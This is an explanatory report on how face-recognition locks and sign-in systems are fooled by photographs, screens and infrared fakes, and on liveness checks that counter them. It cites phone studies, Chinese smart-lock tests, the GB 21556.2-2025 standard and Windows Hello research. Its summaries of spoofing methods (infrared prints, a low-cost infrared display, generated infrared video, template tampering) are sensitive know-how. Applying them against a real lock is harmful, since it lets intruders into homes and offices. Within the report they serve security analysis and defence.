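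The study tested only five matchers, three of them of one kind, which is too few to establish a general law. Its results fit the simpler explanation that a matcher accepts photographs of its users about as often as it accepts the users. At the stricter threshold, FaceNet accepted 99.5% of genuine attempts and 99.8% of attacks, and VGG-Face accepted 96.2% and 92.7%. ISV accepted only 36.1% of attacks, but also only 55% of genuine attempts. A more accurate matcher recognises its users more reliably, both in person and in photographs. A worse matcher would be a poor defence, because it keeps photographs out largely by failing to recognise the people in them.

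The published margins of error for FaceNet and LightCNN, a few tenths of a percentage point, are too narrow because the attacks imitated only 47 enrolled people, and repeated recordings of one person tend to succeed or fail together. If the photographs of all 47 had succeeded every time, that would support a success rate of at least 94% with 95% confidence, which is still more than thirteen times Android's limit for Class 3.

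Gonzalez and Moles (2022), in *Facial Recognition Research*, tested five Android models with ordinary front cameras for the security firm IOActive. They enrolled five people and normally made 20 attempts per person on each phone, using both flat images and three-dimensional masks. They unlocked every phone for at least one of the five people. One of the phones, a OnePlus 7 Pro, had software that calculated a liveness score before comparing the face, so including a liveness check does not guarantee that a phone will reject a fake.

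### The source and quality of the photograph

*Evaluating the Resilience of Face Recognition Systems against Malicious Attacks* (Omar and Ivrissimtzis, 2015) compared photographs from different sources. The two Durham University researchers tested four face-login programs, two for Windows and two for Android, with five people in Amman, Jordan. They displayed most of the photographs on a phone screen instead of printing them. One program had an optional blink check, which they left off.

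| Source of the photograph | Attempts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New close-up taken during the experiment | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| The person's identity card | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Internet or social media | 60 | 20 | 33% |

The new close-ups had an advantage because the person's hair, age and lighting were the same as at enrolment. Older pictures failed partly because they differed from the template in all these respects, as a live visitor's face does months after enrolling. A lock that accepts a visitor with a new haircut will therefore probably accept an old photograph as well.

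Fine detail mattered much less. The close-ups still worked after compression to 1–5% of their original file size. This fits how a matcher works, since alignment shrinks the face to a small standard image and discards most of the detail in a large file. It also explains how office prints on plain paper could open 19 phones. Poor printing might leave more evidence for a liveness check to detect, but it does little to hide the person's identity.

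The quality of an attack can still affect its success slightly. Mohammadi and colleagues found that videos on the newest and best screens were generally more successful than those in the older collections. The most successful attacks showed frontal faces in good light. In some of the least successful, the software had misplaced the eyes, probably because of shadows or reflections from glasses, and the same mistake can shut out a live person.

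Success also depended on whose photograph it was. One of the five people in the Amman experiment accounted for four of the seven successes with identity cards and eight of the 20 with internet pictures. Gonzalez and Moles also found differences between people, but tested too few people to say whether skin tone, camera contrast or biased training data caused them. Even 20 rejections in a row for one person are weak evidence, because the phone may still accept up to 14% of attempts in the long run.

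### Why a higher threshold is a weak defence

No threshold separates an enrolled person from a photograph of them, because the two score in nearly the same range. Raising the threshold does work against strangers, whose scores are far lower.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose an owner's scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Prints of the owner lose a little in copying and have a mean of 0.65 with the same spread. Strangers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, a threshold t produces these rates:

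owner refused = Φ((t − 0.70) / 0.10)

prints accepted = 1 − Φ((t − 0.65) / 0.10)

| Threshold | Owner refused | Prints accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 93% |
| 0.60 | 16% | 69% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.80 | 84% | 7% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the system already refuses practically every stranger, so raising it adds almost no protection against them. To reduce the share of prints accepted to Android's 7%, the maker has to raise the threshold to 0.80, where the system refuses the owner five times out of six. The mean scores of the owner and the prints are only half a standard deviation apart. Accepting at most 7% of prints while refusing the owner at most 5% of the time would require a gap of about 3.1 standard deviations. The prints' mean score would then have to be 0.39 instead of 0.65, which would take very poor likenesses.

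The five real matchers behaved similarly. The stricter threshold reduced FaceNet's acceptance of attacks by 0.1 percentage points. It reduced ISV's by much more, but ISV then refused 45% of genuine attempts.

Sophos News reports an apparent exception in the 2019 phone test: an Honor phone and several LG models rejected the photograph only in a strict mode. If that mode only raised the threshold, the photographs must have scored noticeably lower than the owners on those phones, perhaps because the matchers were less tolerant of changes in the picture. The mode may also have switched on an additional check. The reports do not explain the mode or give the number of owners it refused, which would show whether it was usable.

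A separate liveness score avoids the conflict because it measures something on which live faces and prints differ more than they do in resemblance to the enrolled user. A lock can then keep a matching threshold that suits its users and set another one for liveness. The liveness threshold will still wrongly reject some live faces, at a rate called the BPCER.

### From phones to doors

The matching results apply to doors almost unchanged, because door locks use the same kinds of embedding and compare them in the same way. The entry system that Yaghoubi and colleagues built accepted a photograph, and testers have since opened commercial door locks with photographs. The failure rates for phone models, such as the 64% in one sample, cannot be used to estimate how many locks would fail, because locks come from other makers and often have other sensors.

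A door also has more enrolled people. Suppose a print works reliably for one person in ten and never for the rest, an extreme version of the differences that the Amman and IOActive tests found. A phone with one owner then has a 10% chance of being vulnerable. A door that searches the templates of 20 people is vulnerable if a print works for any of them, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

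Requiring a card before the face scan lowers the risk towards that of a phone, because only a photograph of the cardholder could then open the door.

An attacker must take a phone before trying to unlock it, and the owner will usually notice that it is missing. People can always reach a front door from the street, often with nobody watching at night, so repeated attempts matter more there. If a lock accepts 7% of prints and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 30%. Phones limit this risk by requiring a passcode after several failures. If a door did this for everyone, any passer-by could disable face entry for the whole household, though residents with a code or key could still get in.

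Because a lock is fixed in place, its designers know the height of the camera and roughly where visitors stand. They also have more room than phone designers for the infrared or depth sensors that reject prints. However, a lock's liveness check has to work in whatever light reaches the porch, whereas a phone's owner can turn away from the sun or walk to a lamp.

Phones also have protections besides face unlock. Motorola told Which? that its phones ask for a PIN, password or pattern after a restart or four hours without use, and most British banking apps don't accept a weak face unlock. At a door, anyone who fools the face reader can walk straight in. A four-hour rule would make sense for a phone that its owner checks all day, but at a family's front door, people would have to enter a code nearly every time they came home. An office could accept a face alone while a receptionist is present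 and require a code as well at other times.

Warnings that a photograph can fool the system are also less useful for a door than for a phone. The person setting up a phone reads the warning and decides whether to risk their own messages. At a shared entrance, the installer reads it, and the residents or employees who depend on the lock may never learn of the risk.

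## Chinese smart door locks opened with a photograph

Chinese authorities and consumer groups have tested smart door locks. Probably in early 2019, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) examined 40 leading smart locks after online videos showed people opening such locks in unexpected ways. Sixth Tone's *China's 'Smart Locks' Are Vulnerable to Hackers, CCTV Reports* says the investigators could compromise about 15% of them, or six locks, and that photographs opened some face-recognition locks. The 15% is not a failure rate for photographs, because the investigation also covered other weaknesses. One of the videos, for instance, showed a small device opening a lock with an electromagnetic pulse.

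The consumer associations of Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, three neighbouring areas in northern China, jointly tested 38 locks. 环球网's *智能门锁比较试验 超八成可用假指纹解锁*, a Chinese news report, says artificial fingerprints opened 32 of them, including all 14 whose makers had advertised a check for live fingers. South China Morning Post's *Are smart locks safe* gives the result as 32 of 36, so two of the 38 were probably not in the fingerprint test. With 36 as the total, the failure rate is 89% rather than 84%. The associations' later test of face recognition has a similar problem with its total, which matters much more to the result.

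### Three failures out of an unstated number

In 2026 the same associations tested 30 locks from 20 brands. Photographs opened three face-recognition locks, according to OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026), an entry of 16 April in a database of AI incidents. On 7 May the state broadcaster CCTV showed one researcher registering with a lock and another opening it with a photograph of the first. SAYS's *Some Smart Locks In China Can Be Unlocked Using Just A Photo*, a Malaysian report on the broadcast, also mentions 12 locks that opened with duplicated key cards.

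The most detailed breakdown comes from 新浪网's *2026年智能门锁推荐* (2026), an AI-generated buying guide on the Chinese portal Sina:

| Weakness | Locks with the feature | Locks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Key card can be copied | 19 | 12 |
| Account details and commands sent unencrypted | 27 | 3 |
| Face recognition accepts a photograph | Not given | 3 |

The guide is a weak source, and the OECD's summary is AI-generated too, so both may repeat the same news reports. But the guide's numbers fit a separate count. 中华网's *入户门消费投诉逐年攀升* (2026), an article promoting a lock maker, says 13 of the 30 locks had security faults. The guide names Qingke, Boke and Huanlü as the brands that accepted photographs. Except for Qingke, every brand it names for a photograph or encryption failure is also on its list of locks with copyable cards, so the 12 locks on that list and the one from Qingke make 13.

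None of these accounts gives the number of locks that had face recognition, so they do not establish a failure rate. Three failures would be 10% if all 30 locks had it, and more if fewer did. Face-recognition locks made up 41.5% of smart locks sold through China's established online shops in the first quarter of 2026, according to DoNews' market-research column *2026年值得关注的智能门锁技术及功能赛道* (2026). If the same share of the 30 locks had face recognition, that would be about 12 locks, which gives a rough guess of 25% for the failure rate.

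The sample probably contained more than 12 face-recognition locks, because face recognition is more common in expensive locks and the tested locks cost 936 to 4,500 yuan, while the average smart lock in China sold for 996 yuan in the first half of 2026. With 20 face-recognition locks, the failure rate would be 15%. Even if the number were known, three failures would give only a rough estimate of the rate across the whole market. For three out of 12, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%.

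The accounts also differ on the kind of photograph. The article promoting the lock maker mentions an ordinary print, whereas the buying guide describes flat pictures taken with an infrared camera. Many locks capture the face in near infrared, in which a colour print can look quite unlike skin. If only an infrared picture works, the lock still fails to tell a flat picture from a face, but an intruder could not use a portrait from social media and would have to photograph the resident with an infrared camera.

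### Which threshold makes a door faster

Wei Mingran, deputy director of the China Smart Home Testing Centre, told Chinese media that some companies put speed and ease of use ahead of security. "Lowering the threshold makes the door open faster," Wei said, adding that a higher one is safer but slightly slower. SAYS paraphrases this as a lower threshold for facial recognition, without specifying whether the threshold is for matching a face to a user or for checking that the face is live. A lock may have both thresholds. *智能门锁三维人脸识别应用技术要求* (2023), a draft specification for face locks from 中关村乐家智慧居住区产业技术联盟, an industry alliance in Beijing's technology district, lists separate thresholds for similarity, resistance to fakes and image quality.

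A lower threshold saves time because the camera takes a series of images and the lock can open as soon as one passes. A blurred or badly lit first image may pass at 0.5 but fail at 0.7, in which case the lock stays shut until a better image passes. Comparing the score with the threshold takes the same time at either setting.

A lower matching threshold would shorten that wait, but it is a poor explanation for why photographs opened the locks. A good print scores nearly as high as its subject, so it would usually have passed the stricter threshold too. Lowering the threshold mainly makes it easier for people who are not enrolled to get in, especially relatives who resemble a resident. It might also let in a few more photographs that are poor likenesses, for example because the print has the wrong contrast in infrared.

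Lowering the liveness threshold affects photographs directly. Suppose a lock examines ten images in two seconds and opens at the first one that passes its liveness check. Live faces have a mean liveness score of 0.80 in good light and 0.60 in dim light, and prints have a mean of 0.40. All the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and every image that passes also matches a template. With these invented values, and treating the images as independent, the result is:

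| Liveness threshold | Images needed in good light | Images needed in dim light | Live people refused in dim light | Prints accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 18% | 1.3% |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.2 | almost none | 82% |

The second and third columns give the average number of images the lock would need if it could keep trying. In good light, the lower threshold saves about 0.04 seconds, too little to notice. In dim light, it cuts the average wait from 1.3 seconds to about 0.25 seconds and nearly eliminates refusals. A maker whose customers complain about slow doors at night has a strong reason to lower the threshold.

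However, prints also get in far more often. At a threshold of 0.50, a single image of a print passes only 16% of the time, but there are ten chances for one to pass. Consecutive images of a real print look much alike, so the extra chances help a print get in less than the table suggests. A maker could require several images in a row to pass, but at this camera speed, five would take a second.

Wei's explanation is therefore plausible if it refers to liveness, but there may be no threshold that would have helped. If a lock's sensor records nearly the same thing from an infrared photograph as from a face, their liveness scores overlap, and a stricter setting refuses residents as well as photographs. The associations could check this by recording the match and liveness scores every time a photograph opens a door.

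### Selling speed

Competition pushes makers to build faster locks, because shoppers can see how fast a lock opens but not how well it rejects fakes. One lock that DoNews recommends recognises a face in half a second. The draft specification allows two seconds from the moment the lock wakes to the end of verification, and recommends 1.5. The two times may not start at the same point, but a maker could evidently spend longer on liveness checks and still meet the draft's limit.

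Philips' *人脸识别智能门锁* (2023), a leaflet for a lock with two cameras, promises a door that opens without the visitor doing anything. It also promises a false match rate of at most one in a million, but that rate covers only strangers. The leaflet says the lock can detect pictures and videos, without giving an error rate for this.

Price matters as well. The average price of a smart lock fell by 5.6% in the year to the first half of 2026, and two thirds of those sold online cost less than 1,000 yuan. The article promoting a lock maker says competitors often respond to falling prices by fitting the cheapest biometric module. The maker has an interest in that claim, but a cheap module would explain a weak liveness check at least as well as a badly chosen threshold.

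A touchless face-recognition lock can open when a resident doesn't mean to unlock it. 中华网's *新国标落地后，2000元档智能锁怎么选* (2026), an advertisement for a Qingke lock written as a review, describes residents who glance back while waiting for the lift and see the door unlock again. Neither the false match rate nor the false non-match rate includes these openings, because the lock has correctly matched a resident's face. Qingke's solution is to require a touch on the screen in such situations, which gives up some of the convenience that the lock's makers advertise.

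### What the mandatory standard requires

China now has a mandatory standard that covers these locks. SAMR's *Technical requirements for lock safety* (2025), numbered GB 21556.2-2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. It classes smart locks as electronic burglary-resistant locks and includes facial features among the "biometric keys" that can open them. It grades electronic locks A, B or C, with C the most secure. A binding annex sets out the types of spoofing attack.

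Before this, no Chinese lock standard required resistance to fake faces. 中华网's *智能锁新国标C级认证落地，谁拿到了家庭安防的“最高通行证”？* (2026), a promotional article, cites an official training video on the previous national standard. That standard, from 2008, had one clause on electronic locks, which covered only their mechanical protection and basic electrical performance. A 2019 police-industry standard added limits on false recognition but set no requirement for photographs or masks, so a lock could meet every rule in force and still open to a picture of its owner.

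According to the same article, grades A and B of the new standard protect against flat fakes such as photographs and videos, and grade C also protects against lifelike masks and model heads. Locks of any grade may be sold, and a buyer worried only about photographs does not need grade C. The standard lets makers choose the technology.

The letter C can mislead buyers, because shops have long advertised "grade C cylinders". That grade comes from a standard for mechanical locks and describes how long the cylinder resists picking and similar techniques, so a lock can have a grade C cylinder and a poor face reader. In *新国标落地,千元档华为智能门锁 M2安全又好用*, the journalist 张 (2026) explains the new grades for complete locks and then praises a Huawei lock for its grade C cylinder, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the grade of the complete lock.

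These descriptions don't state how often a lock may accept a fake face or the minimum number of attacks a test must include, and a requirement to resist photographs means little without those figures. If ten attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, compared with 0.03% if 10,000 all fail. A buyer who asks for a lock's test report should check the number of attempts as well as the grade.

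The standard covers locks like the three that accepted photographs, but it probably did not apply when they were made. The associations must have bought and tested them before the OECD's entry appeared, which was only six weeks after the standard took effect. The first lock to pass at grade C, a Qingke model, did so on 9 March. The promotional article also quotes unnamed industry figures who blame such failures mainly on products built to the old rules. The test is therefore evidence of what the old rules allowed but does not show whether the new ones work.

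The reports on the test contain no replies from the makers. The nearest thing to one is the same promotional article, which says Qingke's official online shops no longer sell models built to the old standard and that its main current models have passed at grade C. That may reassure new customers, but the article doesn't mention a repair or software update for people who already have one of the older locks.

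### How a specification turns a porch into a test

The 2023 draft from 中关村乐家智慧居住区产业技术联盟 shows in much more detail how a laboratory could test a face lock. It is not part of the mandatory standard, and its grades are different although they use the same letters:

| Draft grade | Enrolled people refused | False matches | Flat fakes accepted as live | Masks and heads accepted as live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
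| A | at most 10% | at most 1 in 100,000 | under 0.1% | under 5% |
| B | at most 8% | at most 1 in 200,000 | under 0.05% | under 3% |
| C | at most 5% | at most 1 in 1,000,000 | under 0.005% | under 1% |

Every grade must also accept live faces more than 99% of the time, which means a BPCER below 1%.

The test lighting ranges from 0 to 40,000 lux, or to 100,000 lux for locks meant for full sun. The laboratory divides this into a dark setting of 0 to 10 lux, an ordinary setting of 10 to 3,000 lux with three colours of lamp, and strong light from the side or from behind the person. The experimental doors were never tested in several of these conditions. But a camera can still work at 10 lux, so a laboratory that tests only at the top of the dark range would learn little about how a lock performs on an unlit porch.

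People enrol with their heads within 10 degrees of straight ahead. The lock must then recognise them with up to 30 degrees of yaw, 30 degrees of sideways tilt and 20 degrees of tilt up or down. Testers stand 40 and 80 centimetres from the lock, at simulated heights from 1.35 to 1.9 metres. The draft requires recognition only when the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth are all visible, so a lock can reach the top grade and still refuse everyone in a mask or dark glasses.

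At each combination of light and distance, every tester makes at least 150 attempts: 50 at different heights, 50 with different head positions, and 25 each with and without ordinary glasses. With six kinds of light and two distances, ten people make about 18,000 attempts. Ten is the minimum number of testers, and a group that size includes just one child and one person over 60. Even if a lock admits all ten every time, it might still regularly fail for as many as 26% of the population.

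The draft also combines all these attempts into a single refusal rate, which can hide a serious weakness. A lock that refuses half of all attempts in the dark and none in the other five kinds of light has an overall rate of 8.3%. It passes at grade A, although residents who come home at night would have to try twice on average. Separate limits for each kind of light would prevent this.

To test the rate of false matches, the maker supplies at least a million sets of facial features. The laboratory mixes them with data from its own testers and uses software to compare pairs that belong to different people. This is the only practical way to check a rate of one in a million. Under the draft, the laboratory must check that the maker's data are not forged, but it does not have to check whether the maker also trained the matcher on them, which would make false matches seem rarer than they are.

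The fakes include whole and cut-out prints, pictures and videos on screens, and masks and model heads in materials from paper to ceramic. Testers present them at various angles and in the same kinds of light as live faces. The draft sets no minimum number of attacks, but its limits are so low that a laboratory would need many to show that a lock meets them. By the Rule of 3, it would take 3,000 independent attacks with flat fakes, all unsuccessful, for grade A, and an unrealistic 60,000 for grade C.

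Pooling the results can also hide a weakness here. The draft lists 13 kinds of mask and 10 kinds of model head. If a laboratory tests them equally often and a lock accepts one kind every time but rejects all the others, its acceptance rate is 1 in 23, or 4.3%. That is below the 5% limit for grade A, even though anyone with the right kind of mask would pass the liveness check. The limits for flat fakes are much lower, so a lock that always accepts one kind is far less likely to meet them.

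In a separate test of the complete lock, people enrol and testers then attack it with fakes of those people. An attack counts as successful only if the door unlocks. The draft explains how to calculate the success rate, which is the measure that matters most to a resident, but sets no limit for it in any grade.

The draft also requires a lock to switch off face recognition for at least 90 seconds after a number of failed attempts chosen by the maker. If the maker allows five attempts of two seconds each, somebody could make 180 attempts in an hour. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding in that hour would be about 16%. A lockout that grew longer after each round would be safer. The draft also lets a lock update its templates with faces it has just accepted. If it accepts a photograph, the photograph may become part of the template,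 and the next photograph could then score higher.

### Commercial access-control devices

In *No Entry*, the security company Trend Micro reports that some of the office entry devices it examined also accepted a static image, such as a picture on a phone. Companies bought many of these devices during the pandemic so that employees would not have to touch anything. *No Entry* does not name the devices, give the number that failed or include replies from their makers, so it shows that the weakness exists in commercial products but not how common it is.

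If the buying guide is right about the infrared photographs, opening the Chinese locks required a kind of picture that few people have of anyone else. The devices Trend Micro tested accepted an ordinary picture on a phone, and the company points out that an attacker who knows an employee's name may find a clear portrait online.

Trend Micro also found ways to bypass the face check. Some devices had an exposed data port, and some exchanged unencrypted messages with the server that manages them. Either fault could let an intruder enrol as a new user and then open the door with their own live face, so liveness detection offers no protection against this. Unencrypted commands similarly put three of the 30 Chinese locks at risk.

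## Windows Hello and the sensors that detect a live face

According to one account, the photographs that the three Chinese locks accepted were infrared. If so, the locks had a weakness that had been public since 2017, when Matthias Deeg and Philipp Buchegger of the German security firm SySS unlocked Windows computers with a modified printed photograph of the user. The computers ran Windows Hello, Microsoft's face sign-in, which uses a near-infrared camera to view the user.

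### The print that passed an infrared camera

Windows Hello had a default setting and a stricter one called enhanced anti-spoofing, which only some computers supported. SySS's *Biometricks* gives results for a Dell laptop with an external infrared camera, which did not support the stricter setting, and Microsoft's Surface Pro 4, which did. The Windows version numbers stand for a year and month, so 1607 dates from mid-2016.

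| Windows 10 version | Dell, default setting | Surface, default setting | Surface, enhanced anti-spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1511 | Unlocked | Not tested | Not tested |
| 1607 | Unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| 1703 | Unlocked | Unlocked | Stayed locked |
| 1709 | Unlocked | Unlocked | Stayed locked |

The default setting failed in every test, including those on version 1709, the newest at the time. The results show only whether the print worked, not how many attempts it took.

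Accounts of Microsoft's response differ. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), a blog post by researchers at the security firm ERNW, says Microsoft introduced enhanced anti-spoofing after the finding. But SySS had already bypassed that setting on version 1607, so Microsoft must have strengthened an existing check. The security blogger Cluley writes that Microsoft addressed the weakness with updates in October 2017, which is true for enhanced anti-spoofing but not for the default setting. Cluley also says enhanced anti-spoofing failed on version 1511, which SySS lists as untested.

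A computer upgraded from Windows version 1511 or 1607 to version 1709 still accepted the printed photograph until its user set up face sign-in again. SySS therefore recommended updating Windows, turning on the stricter setting and then enrolling again. The owner of a lock should likewise ask whether a security update protects people who enrolled before it.

Companies can require enhanced anti-spoofing on the computers they manage. According to Tenable's *Configure enhanced anti-spoofing*, Windows does not require it by default, and if an administrator turns on the requirement, computers that don't support enhanced anti-spoofing can't use face sign-in.

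### A screen that infrared cameras can see

The default setting remained vulnerable until 2025. An ordinary screen gives off almost no near infrared, so a phone showing somebody's face looks blank to an infrared camera. Designers of infrared systems had relied on this for protection, but *Red Bleed* (Hu, Wang and Chang, 2025) defeated it with a custom display costing less than $400.

Hu and colleagues tested infrared videos of 22 volunteers on Windows Hello camera modules from Dell, HP and Lenovo. The attack worked for all 22 people, and all three modules were vulnerable. Based on this result, the attack would probably work for at least 87% of users, at 95% confidence. They call it the first successful flat attack on a widely used infrared system, although SySS's print came years earlier.

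Because an attacker might have no infrared video of the user, the team trained a generative model to convert ordinary colour video to infrared, using a few infrared pictures of each person. The converted videos succeeded in 97.7% of attempts on the HP module. When the model had only one infrared picture to learn from, the rate fell to about 61%. The scarcity of infrared portraits is therefore a weaker defence than it was in 2017.

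The default setting used only the infrared camera. Enhanced anti-spoofing also required a good colour image of the face, and it stopped the attack because the infrared display did not provide one. Enhanced anti-spoofing is years older than the display, so this is evidence that it can stop an unfamiliar attack, but not that it would stop a fake that looked right to both cameras.

Microsoft learned of the attack in September 2024 and released a fix on 8 April 2025. According to Microsoft (2025), Windows Hello now requires the colour camera to see a visible face at sign-in. The company warns that sign-in may fail in low light or with the lens covered, and describes this as a deliberate change. The same requirement would be a serious loss for a door lock, because working in the dark is the main reason to fit an infrared camera. The door would need a porch lamp or another way in at night.

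### Attacks that avoid the camera

Other researchers got past Windows Hello by bypassing its camera. Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) describes a flaw that let an attacker plug in a device that imitated a camera and send the computer infrared images of an enrolled user. The attacker needed custom hardware and possession of the computer. Since the fix, Windows Hello has accepted only trusted cameras, and an administrator can block all external ones.

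In 2025, ERNW researchers Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald showed that injected code could make a computer using Windows Hello for Business accept any face or fingerprint, according to Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business*. Insinuator explains that the encryption of the template database uses no secret from outside the computer, so someone with administrator rights can read and change the templates.

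ERNW did this research for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which published its own report in July 2026. According to SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026), the gap exists when Enhanced Sign-in Security is off. This feature protects the biometric data inside the computer and needs special hardware and firmware. It is different from enhanced anti-spoofing, despite the similar name. A better liveness check would not close the gap, as with the office entry devices that let an intruder enrol.

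### What an infrared picture measures

An infrared camera of the kind in Windows Hello records the brightness of each point in the scene at one wavelength, 850 nanometres, as one number per pixel, like a black-and-white photograph. Skin looks quite different from an ordinary screen or many inks at this wavelength, which stops many casual attempts to fool the camera. But a flat object with the right pattern of light and dark produces the same numbers as a face, because brightness alone doesn't show whether an object has depth or is alive.

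Comparing several wavelengths reveals more about the material. The water in skin absorbs light strongly beyond about 1,400 nanometres, so even pale skin looks dark there, while dry paper and many plastics stay brighter. *Liveness Detection Using Implicit 3D Features* (Di Martino, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) cites a system that identifies skin from selected bands between 1,400 and 2,400 nanometres, and rates such methods as resistant even to an accurate model of the head. However, the silicon chips in ordinary cameras cannot record these wavelengths, so a lock would need a much more expensive sensor.

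### Traces of paper and screens

A photograph of a print contains traces that a matcher does not use, such as printer dots and paper grain. A photograph of a screen shows moiré, broad bands that appear when two fine grids overlap. If one screen pixel covers 1.1 camera pixels, the grids realign every 11 camera pixels and produce a band each time.

Software can look for these traces in a single colour picture, so the check needs no extra parts and takes only milliseconds. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Pooshideh, 2022) reports that more than 45% of studies using hand-designed features rely on local binary patterns. The Malaysian entrance used this method to recognise faces, but here it uses the pattern of light and dark pixels to tell skin from paper.

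A camera with too low a resolution can't record these traces. When Di Martino and colleagues tested a method based mainly on texture, its accuracy fell from 97.9% with full-size pictures to 94.9% with pictures a quarter of the width and height, so the error rate more than doubled. A sharper print, a better screen or a blurred lens could have a similar effect.

Neural networks have largely replaced hand-designed features, but Hu and colleagues point out that a network trained only to classify faces as "live" or "fake" may learn the wrong clue, such as the edge of a screen, and that performance often drops on unfamiliar data. Fraunhofer IGD's *Detecting presentation attacks* describes a network designed to detect previously unknown attacks. One half processes colour and the other processes spatial frequencies, where a regular pattern such as printer dots stands out even if it is hard to see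 in the picture.

### Blinking and requested movements

Other checks look for signs of life, such as a blink, a change of expression or the faint change in skin colour with each heartbeat. A passive check waits for the sign to appear, while an active check prompts the person to do something, such as turn their head.

Waiting for a blink takes too long at a door. If people blink 15 times a minute at random moments, a lock that waited two seconds would see no blink from 61% of live people (e^(−0.5)) and would reject them. It would have to wait 12 seconds to detect a blink from 95% of them. Asking for a blink is faster, but the visitor has to notice and understand the request.

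A blink check can detect a still photograph, but a video can show a person blinking. Pooshideh also notes that attackers cut openings in prints to get past checks on the eyes and mouth. An unpredictable request is harder to satisfy with a recording, particularly if the software checks the timing of the movement. Active checks are less suitable for people who cannot see the instructions or make the movement. None of these checks works in the dark with only a colour camera.

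### Parallax and depth

When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift across its picture more than distant ones. This effect, parallax, separates a face from a sheet of paper. If the camera moves by b and a point is at distance Z, the point shifts by

shift = f × b / Z

where f is the focal length of the lens measured in pixels. Suppose f is 600 pixels, the camera moves 40 mm, the eyes are 500 mm away and the tip of the nose is 30 mm closer. The eyes shift by 48.0 pixels and the nose by 51.1, so the nose moves about 3 pixels against the rest of the face. On a print facing the camera at 500 mm, everything shifts by 48.0 pixels. If the print is tilted, the shift changes steadily from one edge to the other, with no bump at the nose.

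The effect weakens quickly with distance. At one metre, the nose moves only 0.7 pixels more than the eyes, a difference that a cheap camera could easily miss.

A lock with one camera can obtain the two views as the visitor moves, which costs nothing extra but takes time. A video can also fool it. Di Martino and colleagues explain that when a motionless tablet shows a head turning, the features move across the picture just as they do on a real head. A stereo pair of cameras avoids this problem by taking both views at the same moment, so the tablet appears flat whatever it shows.

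Full stereo calculation matches small patches of the two pictures to find the shift at every point. In the 2018 tests this took 2.2 seconds and classified 96.7% of pictures correctly. The team also tried a shortcut that lines up the two pictures at the tip of the nose and estimates the remaining shift from brightness:

shift ≈ (left picture − right picture) / (change in brightness per pixel in the right picture)

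If brightness rises by 5 levels per pixel at a point where the pictures differ by 10 levels, the shift is about 2 pixels. This shortcut took 25 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent finding the face, and reached 97.8% accuracy with a small neural network. But it needed most of the face. With only the nose region and a simpler classifier, accuracy was 78.9%, possibly because the cameras were only 4 cm apart.

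A structured-light sensor replaces one of the cameras with a projector that casts dots or stripes. These shift according to the same formula, with b as the distance between projector and camera. Because the sensor supplies its own pattern, it can measure smooth skin in complete darkness, where two ordinary cameras would find nothing to match.

Light takes only 0.2 billionths of a second to cover the extra 30 mm to the eyes and back, so most time-of-flight sensors flicker the light very fast and measure how far the returning flicker lags behind, instead of timing a single pulse. At 100 million flickers a second, the delay is 2% of one cycle, and the sensor has to average a lot of light to measure it reliably.

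Direct sun can keep either type of sensor from detecting the light it emits. A bent print has some depth, so the software has to check for the shape of a face, not just for depth. None of these measurements shows that the face is alive, and a solid model of the right shape can pass them all.

### Two pictures under different light

Di Martino and colleagues found a way to use the shape of a face without measuring distance. The camera takes one picture in the existing light and another with an additional lamp. A matt surface returns more light when it faces the lamp directly than when it is at an angle:

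brightness = a × L × cos θ

Here a is the share of light that the surface reflects, L is the strength of the lamp and θ is the angle between the lamp's direction and a line at right angles to the surface. The software then calculates the relative increase at every pixel:

increase = (picture with lamp − picture without lamp) / picture without lamp

Since *a* is a factor in both pictures, it cancels out. This removes the difference between dark and pale skin, and between the eyebrows and the forehead. In the following invented example, the room light is uniform with a strength of 100, and the lamp has a strength of 40.

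| Point on a live face | Share of light reflected | Angle to the lamp | Without lamp | With lamp | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 0.6 | 0° | 60 | 84 | 0.40 |
| Eyebrow | 0.1 | 0° | 10 | 14 | 0.40 |
| Side of the cheek | 0.6 | 60° | 60 | 72 | 0.20 |

On a flat print facing the lamp, the increase is 0.40 everywhere. The printed eyebrow is darker and the cheek may have a printed shadow, but the paper under both faces the same way. A bent print produces a smooth gradient without the relief of a nose. A screen gives off its own light, so the lamp changes it relatively little, apart from reflections.

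The team tested the method on 17 people, flat prints, bent prints and screens, collecting 7,503 pairs of pictures. The room light ranged from 100 to 400 lux, and the lamp made the faces 20% to 50% brighter. The software aligned the two pictures and calculated the increase in brightness over part of the face. A small neural network then classified 99.8% of the pairs correctly. The whole process took 29 milliseconds, not counting the time to take the second picture.

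That accuracy comes from a random division of the pairs, so the same people appeared in training and testing. When the team tested the network on people it had not trained on, accuracy fell to 97.8%, and the error rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. The higher error rate is the relevant one for a lock whose users were not in the training data.

The team also tested a classifier, trained on the webcam pictures, with a phone and a laptop that had not been used in training. It detected all 58 attacks and rejected one of 29 live faces. This is encouraging, but with so few tests, the true rate could be as high as 5% for successful attacks and about 15% for rejected live faces.

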